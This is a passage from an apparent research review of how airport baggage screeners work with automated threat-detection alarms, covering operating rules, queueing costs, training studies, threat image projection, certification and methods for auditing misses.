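However, automated decision shifts the handling of false alarms to the staff who search the bags. About nine in ten of the bags they receive would be harmless, so they could develop alarm fatigue too and search less thoroughly. Even if they found every bomb sent to them under on-screen resolution, they would have to miss about half of those sent under automated decision to cancel its advantage.

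The advantage of automated decision also depends on how hard the bombs are to recognise. In the 2025 experiment, screeners resolving alarms on screen caught 90–93% of bombs that were not inside electronic devices. Automated decision could have raised detection of these bombs by no more than 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with about 40 for bombs in electronics.

### Searches, staff and queues

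In 2022, Huegli and colleagues recommended that airports with advanced multi-view machines let passengers leave electronics in their bags, but search every bag that raises an explosives alarm and still have screeners inspect every image. Hättenschwiler and colleagues had already favoured automated decision in 2018. In 2025, Huegli and colleagues proposed automated decision or clear instructions to stop miscues from causing screeners to miss weapons. They acknowledged the objection that false alarms can slow a checkpoint.

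The objection is serious, because a search takes minutes while a screener can dismiss an alarm in seconds. Suppose a lane produces 300 images an hour and each search takes two minutes. With the 2022 figures for electronics in bags, on-screen resolution would lead to about 10 needless searches an hour and occupy one member of staff for 21 minutes. Automated decision would lead to about 35, which would take 70 minutes, so one person could not keep up. With a machine with a 20% false alarm rate, the searches would take about 134 minutes an hour, enough work for at least three people.

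Huegli and colleagues, citing airports and manufacturers, wrote in 2022 that tomography could soon bring false alarm rates below 5%. At a rate of 5%, automated decision would lead to about 24 needless searches an hour, or 47 minutes of work. One person could handle the work on average, but if the bags arrived at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly four minutes before each search, compared with about half a minute under on-screen resolution. Bags that arrive close together have to wait even if the searcher is idle at other times.

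Leaving electronics in bags would recover some of this time. In the table, on-screen resolution with trays sends 9% of harmless images to search, which is close to the 12% for automated decision with electronics in bags. An airport that switched from the first arrangement to the second might not need more searches per passenger, because it would screen fewer images per passenger.

The parts of a checkpoint affect one another, so simple averages cannot show how a change to one part will affect throughput. For example, a test for traces of explosive may delay nobody when the lane is quiet, but cause a backlog if it takes staff away from opening bags. Sterchi and Schwaninger (2016) therefore modelled the process on a computer in *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput*.

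CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) describes a simulation of checkpoint screening. The researchers took its parameters from an experiment on how people worked with an automated detection system and from an analysis of the work at a checkpoint. They tested 15 false alarm rates for the system and also varied the screeners' experience and the time needed to resolve an alarm with trace detection. They simulated an hour of screening 200 times for each of 192 combinations, or 38,400 hours in all. CASRA estimates that the same tests would take about six years at a real checkpoint.

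According to CASRA, the simulations allowed Sterchi and Schwaninger to recommend ways of using EDSCB that would increase security without slowing passengers. This is evidence that the two aims can be compatible, but not that every airport could use automated decision without slowing passengers. CASRA does not give the false alarm rate at which queues begin to grow, which would depend on an airport's staff numbers and layout. CASRA also notes that security staff sometimes depart from the official process when they find a quicker way to work, so a simulation based on the written procedure may not accurately represent a real checkpoint.

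The dispute is partly about who should bear the consequences of each design. On-screen resolution keeps the queue short, but screeners will clear some bags with true alarms, and nobody at the checkpoint sees these errors unless the bag contains a test item. Automated decision leads to longer waits and larger search teams, which are visible at once. Airport managers may therefore give too much weight to the burden of searches, which is underweighted in experiments that measure only detection.

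With a graded alarm, an airport could search every bag that triggers a strong alarm and let screeners judge the weaker ones. With Zhou's most reliable aid, the stronger alarm, "Danger", marked 80% of the forbidden items and 4% of the harmless bags, while "Danger" and "Warning" together marked 90% and 10%. If screeners accepted the weaker alarms at the rates from the 2022 experiment, the checkpoint would catch about 85% of the forbidden items and search about 5% of the harmless bags, before counting anything screeners found without an alarm. Compared with searching every bag with an alarm, this would halve the needless searches and reduce detection by about 5 percentage points. Zhou did not test such a rule, and the calculation combines a student experiment on weapons with a screener experiment on bombs.

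## Studies of training and feedback

An airport that lets screeners resolve alarms on screen depends on their judgement of each alarm. Training could improve that judgement by teaching screeners to recognise targets without help, by telling them how often the machine is wrong, or by having them practise with a machine that makes mistakes. Recognition training has the strongest support, because researchers compared its results among hundreds of working screeners. The EDSCB experiments told every screener the machine's error rates, so they could not measure the effect of knowing them. The main experiments on practising with machine failures used students who supervised a simulated spacecraft.

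### Learning to recognise targets

Screeners can learn to recognise complete bombs within months. At two mid-size European airports, 372 screeners trained on a computer for about 20 minutes a week and took the same image test at the start, after three months and after six. Of these, 181 used X-Ray Tutor, a program that starts each person on easy images and moves to harder ones as they improve. The other 191 used one of two conventional programs, which had fewer threat images and did not adapt to the user.

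Before training, both groups found bombs much harder to detect than guns. After six months, the X-Ray Tutor group detected bombs at least as well as guns. For security reasons, the researchers published effect sizes instead of detection rates. In the first three months, sensitivity to targets from the program's library rose by about 1.2 standard deviations at one airport and 1.8 at the other. For similar-looking targets that were not in the library, the gains were 0.9 and 1.2. One conventional program produced no measurable gain, and the other produced a small one.

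The test may have overstated the benefit of X-Ray Tutor because it used that program's interface, which the other group did not see every week. The gain may also not extend to a bomb of an unfamiliar design, because the researchers chose the untrained targets to resemble the trained ones. Every bomb in the test was complete, so the trial did not measure detection of bare explosive, the target for which screeners in the 2020 experiment ignored about half of the true alarms.

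Screeners who use tomography have to learn a new kind of image. Wyssenbach, Kaufmann and Schwaninger (2025), in *3D Object Training Beyond the 2D Screen*, let psychology students handle lifelike virtual models of guns, gun parts, knives and other items. As the student turned the model, a tomography image of the same item turned with it. Seventeen students trained with a virtual reality headset and 16 with an ordinary monitor, in six 20-minute sessions over two weeks. Another 17 had no training. All three groups took a test of 200 tomography images before and after, and 40 of the images contained an item similar to one from the training.

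| Group | Hit rate, before and after | False alarm rate, before and after | d_a, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 65%, 75% | 18%, 8% | 1.12, 1.79 |
| Monitor | 69%, 78% | 16%, 11% | 1.29, 1.78 |
| No training | 65%, 66% | 18%, 12% | 1.10, 1.34 |

The untrained students also raised fewer false alarms the second time, presumably because they had learned from taking the test, so the clear benefit of training was a higher hit rate. Some of that benefit may reflect patience as well as knowledge, because in the second test the headset group spent 14.9 seconds on each harmless image and the monitor group spent 16.6, compared with 13.5 for the untrained students.

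The headset group improved significantly more than the monitor group on d′ but not on d_a, which Sterchi and colleagues consider the better measure for this task. Students enjoyed the headset more, but that is a weak reason for an airport to buy headsets. Wyssenbach and colleagues also had no group that used ordinary computer-based training, and their items included no bombs. The same three researchers worked with airport screeners in *Segmentation influences learning* (2025), but it examined how people acquire knowledge from virtual reality and video.

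Better recognition should help screeners judge alarms, because it gives them something to check an alarm against. A hypothetical screener who accepts 10% of false alarms and has a sensitivity (d′) of 1 to targets in framed images would accept 39% of true alarms. If training raised d′ to 2, the screener would accept 76% of true alarms and the same 10% of false ones. With a machine that marks 86% of targets, the share of all targets caught through alarms would rise from 33% to 66%, and staff would search no more harmless bags than before. A screener who reached 76% only by becoming more willing to report targets, with d′ still at 1, would also accept 39% of false alarms.

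Practice with images only helps with threats that screeners can recognise in an image. For bare explosive, a rule that sends every bag with an alarm to secondary search is more promising than further practice.

### Knowing how often the machine errs

The screeners in the 2022 experiment knew the machine's error rates and had practised with feedback, but they still ignored roughly half of the true alarms. All of them had the information, so the experiment does not show whether it helped, and the results might have been worse without it.

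Huegli and colleagues (2025) also gave screeners little preparation for miscues. They told screeners the machine's overall false alarm rate, but not how many of the wrong frames would be miscues. Only four of the 66 practice images contained a knife. If miscues were as common in practice as in the test, screeners in the miscue-only group practised on about two knives with a misplaced frame, and those in the mixed group on about one. That would have given them very little experience from which to learn to keep searching after a misplaced frame.

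Error rates are also awkward to use, because a screener must combine them with the prevalence to work out what fraction of alarms are true. For the 2022 machine at a prevalence of 1.5%, about one alarm in nine is true.

Telling screeners that eight alarms in nine are false might make matters worse, because those who tend to match their answers to the odds would have a new reason to dismiss alarms. The figure is safer if it comes with guidance on how to act on it, such as how much worse it is to miss a bomb than to search a harmless bag.

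### Practising with a machine that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared only warning people that an automated aid can fail with also letting them experience its failures. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair, and students could click on readings to check its output. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. During three 20-minute training units, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other.

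In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

Training with missed alarms greatly reduced omission errors when the aid first missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. These percentages appear to represent 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, although chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

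The difference had almost disappeared by the aid's second miss, when 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others overlooked the fault. The warned students seem to have learned from one miss during the test what they had not learned from the warning. Screeners rarely learn this from ordinary bags because such misses go unnoticed.

Commission errors did not fall. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had seen missed alarms looked at more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the others, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly.

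An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully, but they did not look at more readings when the aid gave no alert. If screeners learn the same way, practice with unmarked bombs would not prepare them for misplaced frames, and airports would have to train them for each error separately.

More checking would not prevent every commission error. About one in five of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had just seen every reading they needed to prove it wrong. On the first nine faults, though, the students who accepted it had looked at an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who rejected it.

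The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft results are compatible with a weaker claim, that training reduces some errors but not others. Participants were tested on the same day as they were trained, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected people more than positive experience with it did. Including failures in training may therefore help prevent omission errors. But baggage screeners already see frequent false alarms, and more failures in training could lead them to dismiss still more true alarms. Bahner and colleagues could not have detected this side effect in their test, because their aid never gave a false alarm. Training for screeners would also need to include plenty of correct alarms.

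### Threats projected into real bags

Threat image projection (TIP) gives many screeners some practice during work. It makes targets appear more often, which should weaken the tendency to miss rare targets, and it gives immediate feedback on each projected threat. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that the feedback could also improve detection, but they infer this from general research on motivation and performance and did not compare screeners with and without TIP.

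Airports also use the TIP hit rate to identify weak screeners. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to work. A high hit rate is good evidence of skill only if the threats look real. In 2022, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from one airport. They found an artefact in 24%, such as a threat that seemed to pass through a solid object or lay at an odd angle to the items around it. They judged 26% of the scenes unrealistic, for example because a gun lay in plain view on a small purse. Most of the problems were in trays of loose items, 65% of which had an artefact or an unrealistic scene, compared with 8% of bags.

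In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) then measured whether artefacts made the same threats easier to find. They had 83 other screeners judge the images in a simulated screening task. Threats at an odd angle were easier to detect, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate for projected threats would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

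So artefacts barely distort an airport's average. However, the estimate leaves out the unrealistic scenes, and the distortion could be larger for weak screeners, whom the measure is supposed to identify. A screener who misses 40% of realistic threats but recognises every oddly angled one would have a measured miss rate of 33% if a sixth of the images were oddly angled. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting threats onto moderately complex bag images, which would reduce artefacts.

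Chance adds further error to a screener's hit rate. In Buser's four-month field study, each screener saw about 270 projected threats, enough to measure a hit rate of 88% to within about 4 percentage points. A single month's images would measure it only to within about 8. Monthly scores are therefore unreliable for ranking screeners who perform at similar levels. Screeners can also raise their hit rate by rejecting more bags, even if many of those bags are harmless.

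### Projecting threats with alarms

A projected bomb is only an image, so an EDSCB has no explosive to detect. Unless the software draws a frame or the machine analyses the merged image, the bomb will appear without an alarm. Screeners would then learn that test bombs are unframed and that the items the machine does frame are harmless. This might keep them searching unmarked bags, but it would also teach them to dismiss alarms.

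To train alarm handling, the software would have to project threats in the following forms and explain each mistake.

| What the screener sees | Error it can reveal | Feedback after the error |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb inside a frame | Dismissing a true alarm | The alarm was correct |
| A bomb in an image without a frame | Omission error | The machine missed a bomb, and where it was |
| A gun or knife outside a frame on something harmless | Ending the search at the frame | Where the weapon was |

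The mix matters because screeners will learn from it. At the airport where Huegli and colleagues ran the 2025 experiment, about half of the projected threats are bombs. Suppose 1,000 images include 20 projected threats, 10 of them bombs, and the frames follow the error rates of the 2022 machine. Seven or eight bombs would have a frame, two or three would not, and about one weapon would have a misplaced frame. At five images a minute, a screener would encounter two or three machine misses in 200 minutes, slightly more than the students encountered in their spacecraft training.

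Miscues would be much rarer, and the machine would also raise about 88 false alarms on ordinary bags, so only about 8% of alarms would be true. The airport would have to project about four times as many bombs for one alarm in four to be true, as in the 2022 experiment. It could also project more miscues and unmarked bombs than the machine produces. This would give screeners more practice but mislead them about how often their machine errs.

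An airport could use the same images to measure how a team handles alarms. At the pace of Buser's field study, each screener would see only about 28 unmarked bombs in four months, too few for a fair individual score, but the 22 screeners together would see more than 600. Ordinary bags would provide false alarms for comparison, since real bombs are so rare that almost every explosives alarm on a bag without a test item is false. The airport would need to record why a screener rejected a bag, because a screener who stops a bag for a water bottle has not accepted the explosives alarm.

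The operating rule limits what TIP can test. Under automated decision, projected bombs inside frames would not test the screener, because those bags go to search whatever the screener thinks. Unmarked bombs and miscues would still be useful. With image on alarm only, a projected threat must come with an alarm or the screener will never see it. TIP could then measure how well screeners judge alarms, but the airport would have to send physical test items through the checkpoint to find out what the machine misses.

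## Evidence from systems in use at airports and stations

Some airports now use software that recognises weapons in cabin bags, so researchers could in principle study its effect on screeners at work. Operators and vendors have mostly announced approvals and faster queues, without giving error rates. The best public figures come from a comparison of human and machine decisions on 33,819 images from an unnamed hub airport.

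### Where screeners use the software

Frankfurt Airport uses APIDS software on more than 50 tomography scanners across all its terminals, according to *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* by Fraport, the airport's operator. Fraport announced this on 22 January 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported. Fraport had tested the software with the German Federal Police for several months, and the results helped get it certified. The announcement does not include a hit rate or false alarm rate.

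Fraport says that staff make the final decision about each item, which would be true whether screeners saw every image or only those with an alarm. It also describes the software as helping staff evaluate X-ray images, which suggests that they still look at all of them. In November 2025, ADS's *Smiths Detection’s iCMORE APIDS is certified by German FPTC* (2025) called the German approval "a clear step toward the ambition of alarm only viewing", so the manufacturer did not yet present such viewing as normal practice.

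Other airports may have gone further. SeeTrue (2026) claimed in January that airports already using its software in image-on-alarm-only mode had seen "immediate gains in throughput". It named no airport and gave no detection figures.

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wants screeners to review fewer images. David Pekoske, then its head, told Congress in 2024 that 3.1 million passengers in a day would produce well over 6 million images, and that constant review was very tiring, according to CDO Magazine's *TSA to use AI to detect prohibited items at US airports*. He expected officers to concentrate better on an image if they knew the machine had flagged it, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024). If the software flagged 5% of 6 million images, officers would review only 300,000. But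 they would learn that most of those alarms were false, which could undo some of the benefit.

TSA has since assessed image-on-alarm-only screening at Nashville's airport, using SeeTrue's software on a tomography scanner. SeeTrue (2026) announced the trial in June and said it followed laboratory tests and a demonstration at Las Vegas. The announcement doesn't state how many bags the trial covered, what the machine missed or how officers handled the alarms. According to a TSA report to Congress, the agency had also assessed software from Pangiam that highlights areas of interest in tomography images. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport announced a collaboration with Pangiam on hand baggage.

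According to Passenger Terminal Today, the system that Maastricht Aachen Airport introduced in July 2026 is for hold baggage, so it is not another example of APIDS at a cabin checkpoint.

Vendors have good reason to emphasise speed and staffing, because an airport can check those claims within days by counting passengers and staff, while a rise in missed knives could go unnoticed for years. A SeeTrue representative, for example, said in 2025 that the company's software allowed "higher throughput with less headcount", according to Passenger Terminal Today's *SeeTrue receives certification for its automated prohibited items detection software*.

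### What certification tests

European laboratories test the machine's performance, not how well a screener works with it. According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, the laboratories test equipment against common standards, but national authorities decide whether airports may use it. Equipment that passes is also eligible for the EU Stamp. The European Commission's 2023 regulation normally requires this marking, at least in pending form, before an airport installs APIDS.

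The Netherlands approved SeeTrue's software in April 2025, and Germany had approved Smiths Detection's by November. The German approval allowed Frankfurt to begin regular use about three months before ECAC listed the system in April 2026.

These tests measure the machine's hit rate, h, in the joint hit rate formula, but not c, the share of true alarms that screeners accept. The difference matters most for APIDS alarms, which European screeners may still dismiss. If the software marked 90% of knives and screeners accepted 80% of those alarms, a lane with image on alarm only would stop 72% of knives, even though the software had passed its test.

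An approval covers only the configuration that the laboratory tested. ECAC's list specifies the algorithm version and the tray models. It also records changes that ECAC has accepted as not affecting detection. But if such a change caused different harmless objects to trigger alarms, screeners would have to relearn which alarms to doubt.

Airports that combine APIDS software with scanners that meet only the lower explosives standards must keep those standards' procedures for large electronics and liquids, so APIDS approval alone does not let passengers leave laptops in their bags.

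TSA joined the European testing programme in June 2025 and also certifies equipment itself. Smiths Detection's prohibited-item software has TSA's Level 2AB certification. Passenger Terminal Today describes this as an explosives detection standard, so the certification does not indicate how many knives the software finds.

### Human and machine decisions on the same bags

In *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran their own detection model on stored real images that more than 100 screeners had already assessed. They then asked a security expert to judge whether the screeners or the model had been right.

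| Expert's verdict and screener's decision | Machine rejected the image | Machine cleared the image |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited item, screener rejected | 7,448 | 339 |
| Prohibited item, screener cleared | 840 | None listed |
| Harmless, screener rejected | 479 | 745 |
| Harmless, screener cleared | 4,473 | 19,495 |

By these counts, screeners caught 90% of the prohibited items and wrongly rejected 5% of the harmless images. The machine caught 96% and wrongly rejected 20%. (Huang and colleagues give "false alarm rates" of 14% and 37%, but those are the shares of rejections that were wrong.) The machine's hit rate was higher mainly because it rejected images more readily. Its d′, which measures how well it told prohibited items from harmless ones, was about 2.6, compared with 3.0 for the screeners.

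Power banks accounted for 82% of the images that screeners rejected, and cosmetics for another 9%. Knives, tools, alcohol, mercury and other rare items together made up 1.6%. About a quarter of images contained a prohibited item, far more than the 2–4% that usually contain a threat at a checkpoint.

The machine did much worse on weapons than one would expect from the 96% figure. Screeners rejected 144 images for items in the rare categories, but Huang and colleagues sort all 13,240 of the machine's rejections into five common categories, none of which includes knives. With image on alarm only, a screener would apparently have seen a bag containing a knife only if something else in it, such as a power bank, had triggered the alarm.

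### The items that both missed

When the screener and the machine agreed, the expert overturned 479 of their 7,927 rejections but none of their 19,495 clearances. The researchers' list of outcomes has no category for an item that both missed. They may have assumed that an image was harmless if both had cleared it, or the expert may have examined all 19,495 and found nothing.

Some items probably got past both the machine and the screeners. Screeners missed about 10% of the items that the machine caught. If they missed the same share of the items that the machine didn't catch, the 339 they found would be about 90% of those items, and about 38 more would have gone undetected. The true number is probably higher, because items that are hard for a machine to detect are often likely to be hard for a person too.

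Taken literally, the table implies that screeners found every item the machine missed but overlooked 10% of those it caught. The data therefore can't be used to measure omission errors, in which the screener misses an item that the machine also missed, because the table leaves those cases out.

### Agreement without influence

There is no sign that the screeners saw the machine's output when deciding. The study therefore can't show automation bias or alarm fatigue, but it shows how much a screener and a machine agree when neither influences the other.

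Screeners who apparently worked without the machine rejected 60% of the images that it rejected and cleared 95% of those it cleared. A manager who found a compliance of 60% and a reliance of 95% in an airport's records might therefore be wrong to conclude that staff were following the machine.

They also rejected 9.7% of the harmless images that the machine had flagged, compared with 3.7% of the other harmless images. Objects that cause false alarms evidently look more suspicious to people too. Expressed as a shift in decision threshold, the difference is about half a standard deviation, as large as the difference among the 2022 screeners who judged electronics inside bags and could see the alarm frames. Screeners would therefore have raised some of the false alarms they accept at a checkpoint even without the machine.

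### A correction to the published comparison

Huang and colleagues used the recorded decisions to estimate how two operating rules would perform. Under their "Reject-priority" rule, which resembles automated decision, the machine's rejections are final and screeners judge the remaining images. Under their "Clear-priority" rule, which is the same as image on alarm only, screeners see only the images that the machine flags.

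They report that Clear-priority would catch 96.1% of the items, the same as the machine alone. But that figure includes 840 items that the machine flagged and the screeners cleared. With the screeners' recorded decisions, the rule would catch 7,448 of 8,627 items, or 86.3%. The following table uses the corrected figure.

| Operating rule | Items caught | Harmless images rejected | Images screeners view |
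|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners alone | 90.3% | 4.9% | 33,819 |
| Machine alone | 96.1% | 19.7% | 0 |
| Reject-priority | 100%, if both missed nothing | 22.6% | 20,579 |
| Clear-priority | 86.3%; published as 96.1% | 1.9% | 13,240 |

Huang and colleagues present Clear-priority as the more balanced rule, with better detection than screeners alone and much less work. Corrected to use the recorded decisions, their analysis shows the rule catching fewer items than screeners alone. It would still remove 61% of the images from their workload and prevent more than half of the needless rejections, which an airport might reasonably value.

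Screeners might also decide differently under the new rule. About 63% of the images they saw would contain a prohibited item, instead of 26%, so they would probably be more willing to reject bags. To match screeners working alone, they would need to accept 94% of the true alarms instead of 90%. Research on prevalence makes this small change plausible. Huang and colleagues warn, however, that Clear-priority could make screeners less vigilant and leave rare items undetected.

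The published time savings are also too large. The researchers divided the total time by the number of images plus second looks, which gives 8.1 seconds for Reject-priority and 6.0 for Clear-priority. Per bag, the times are 13.0 and 8.4 seconds, compared with 21.2 for screeners alone. These figures are accurate only if screeners take the same average time for images with and without an alarm, but those with an alarm may take longer.

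Huang and colleagues recommend Reject-priority for airports and Clear-priority for busy railway and metro stations, where speed matters more. European regulators have allowed "image on alarm only" at airports as well, though screeners there may not dismiss explosives alarms. No station supplied data for the comparison, so applying its results to stations assumes that passengers there carry a similar mix of items. If most of a machine's correct detections were power banks, its results would be weak evidence for a station concerned mainly about knives.

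### Covert tests and audits

The overall result of a covert test shows whether a prohibited item got through a checkpoint, but not whether the machine or the staff missed it. Suppose testers carry 40 simulated bombs and 12 get through. The machine might have missed ten and screeners dismissed two correct alarms, or the reverse. Better software would address the machine's misses, while automating the screeners' decision would address the dismissed alarms. Staff may also have failed to find some of the 12 during secondary search.

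Huang and colleagues cite a 2001 miss rate of 68% at American airports. Even if that second-hand figure is accurate, a single miss rate can't separate the effects of automation bias and alarm fatigue. The overall rate is also uncertain when there are only 40 tests, since a measured miss rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 45%.

*Advance Imaging Technology*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines body scanners, some with human image operators and others with automated target recognition. Automation changes the operator's job much as it does in baggage screening, but results from scanning passengers can't be used as error rates for bags. For baggage, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2021) reports that TSA had identified a need to reduce false alarms before it began replacing more than 2,000 X-ray machines with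 tomography scanners.

The government has also studied how officers respond to alarms. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2023) called research on alarm resolution critical. Agencies may therefore have better evidence than they have published.

Publishing what a machine misses would help attackers, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking results. For example, Huang and colleagues' images are confidential, so nobody else can examine the 19,495 agreed clearances. The Department of Homeland Security has offered developers a set of only 250 artificial baggage images, according to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*. Even if none showed a threat, testing on them would measure a 5% false alarm rate only to within about three percentage points. A 2026 working paper for ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, recommends synthetic data and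 simulations for testing AI in rare situations. These can show what a machine misses, but not whether a tired screener would have dismissed its alarm.

### What ordinary records can show

An airport can measure its machine's false alarm rate for explosives quite accurately without running tests. Almost all alarms on passengers' bags are false, so it can divide the number of alarms by the number of bags. It can also record how many alarms screeners dismiss and how long they take.

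Misses are much harder to count, because most bags that pass are never searched. Under "image on alarm only", where screeners see an image only if the machine raises an alarm, nobody looks at the images it clears. A year of these records could contain millions of correct clearances and thousands of misses, with no way to tell them apart.

To measure automation bias, an airport would have to log the machine's alarm and its location, the screener's decision, and the result of any secondary search. It would also have to search some of the bags that would otherwise go straight back to their owners.

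| Machine and screener | Further check needed | What the check can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, screener rejects the bag | Result of the secondary search | Whether the screener accepted a true or false alarm |
| Alarm, screener clears the bag | Search of a random sample | True alarms that screeners dismissed |
| No alarm, screener rejects the bag | Result of the secondary search | Machine misses that screeners found |
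| No alarm, bag cleared | Search of a random sample | Items that the machine missed and no screener found |

The last check takes the most work. Suppose one bag in 200 contains a weapon that a passenger forgot to remove, and the machine has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 bags, the machine would clear about 94,600, including 50 that contained a weapon. Searching a random 10,000 of the cleared bags, at two minutes each, would take more than 330 hours and turn up about five weapons. From this, the airport could conclude only that the machine's hit rate was probably between 80% and 97%.

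Extra screeners would need about 33 hours to review the images of those 10,000 bags at five images a minute. They would also miss some weapons, so the airport would still need to search a smaller sample by hand. Random searches would find almost no explosives, so the airport would have to use physical test items and record the same details for each one.

### Separating bias from ordinary mistakes

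Even a complete log would not prove that the machine caused a screener's error, because it would contain no decisions made without the machine for comparison.

An airport with on-screen alarm resolution could measure how the machine's output affects screeners by delaying it on a random share of images, perhaps one in 50. Screeners would record a decision before any alarm appeared, then follow the usual procedure. If they found 60% of the knives the machine had not marked when they hadn't yet seen its output, and 45% when they had, the 15-percentage-point difference would measure the harm done by false reassurance. The same comparison would show how many true alarms screeners accept because of the frame on the image and how many they would have reported anyway.

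With image on alarm only, the airport could mix a random, unmarked sample of machine-cleared images into the screener's work. This would reveal some of the machine's misses but restore part of the workload that the arrangement removes. Screeners would also need to know that some images had no alarm, or they might search for the cause of an alarm that never occurred.

Under Gold+, a new American programme, airports that opt in could have private vendors supply both the equipment and the screening staff, according to FedScoop. A vendor would then control the evidence about its own machine's misses and its own employees' mistakes. TSA could use the contract to require access to the full log, and it could publish the difference in detection rates between delayed and immediate alarms without revealing the rates themselves.
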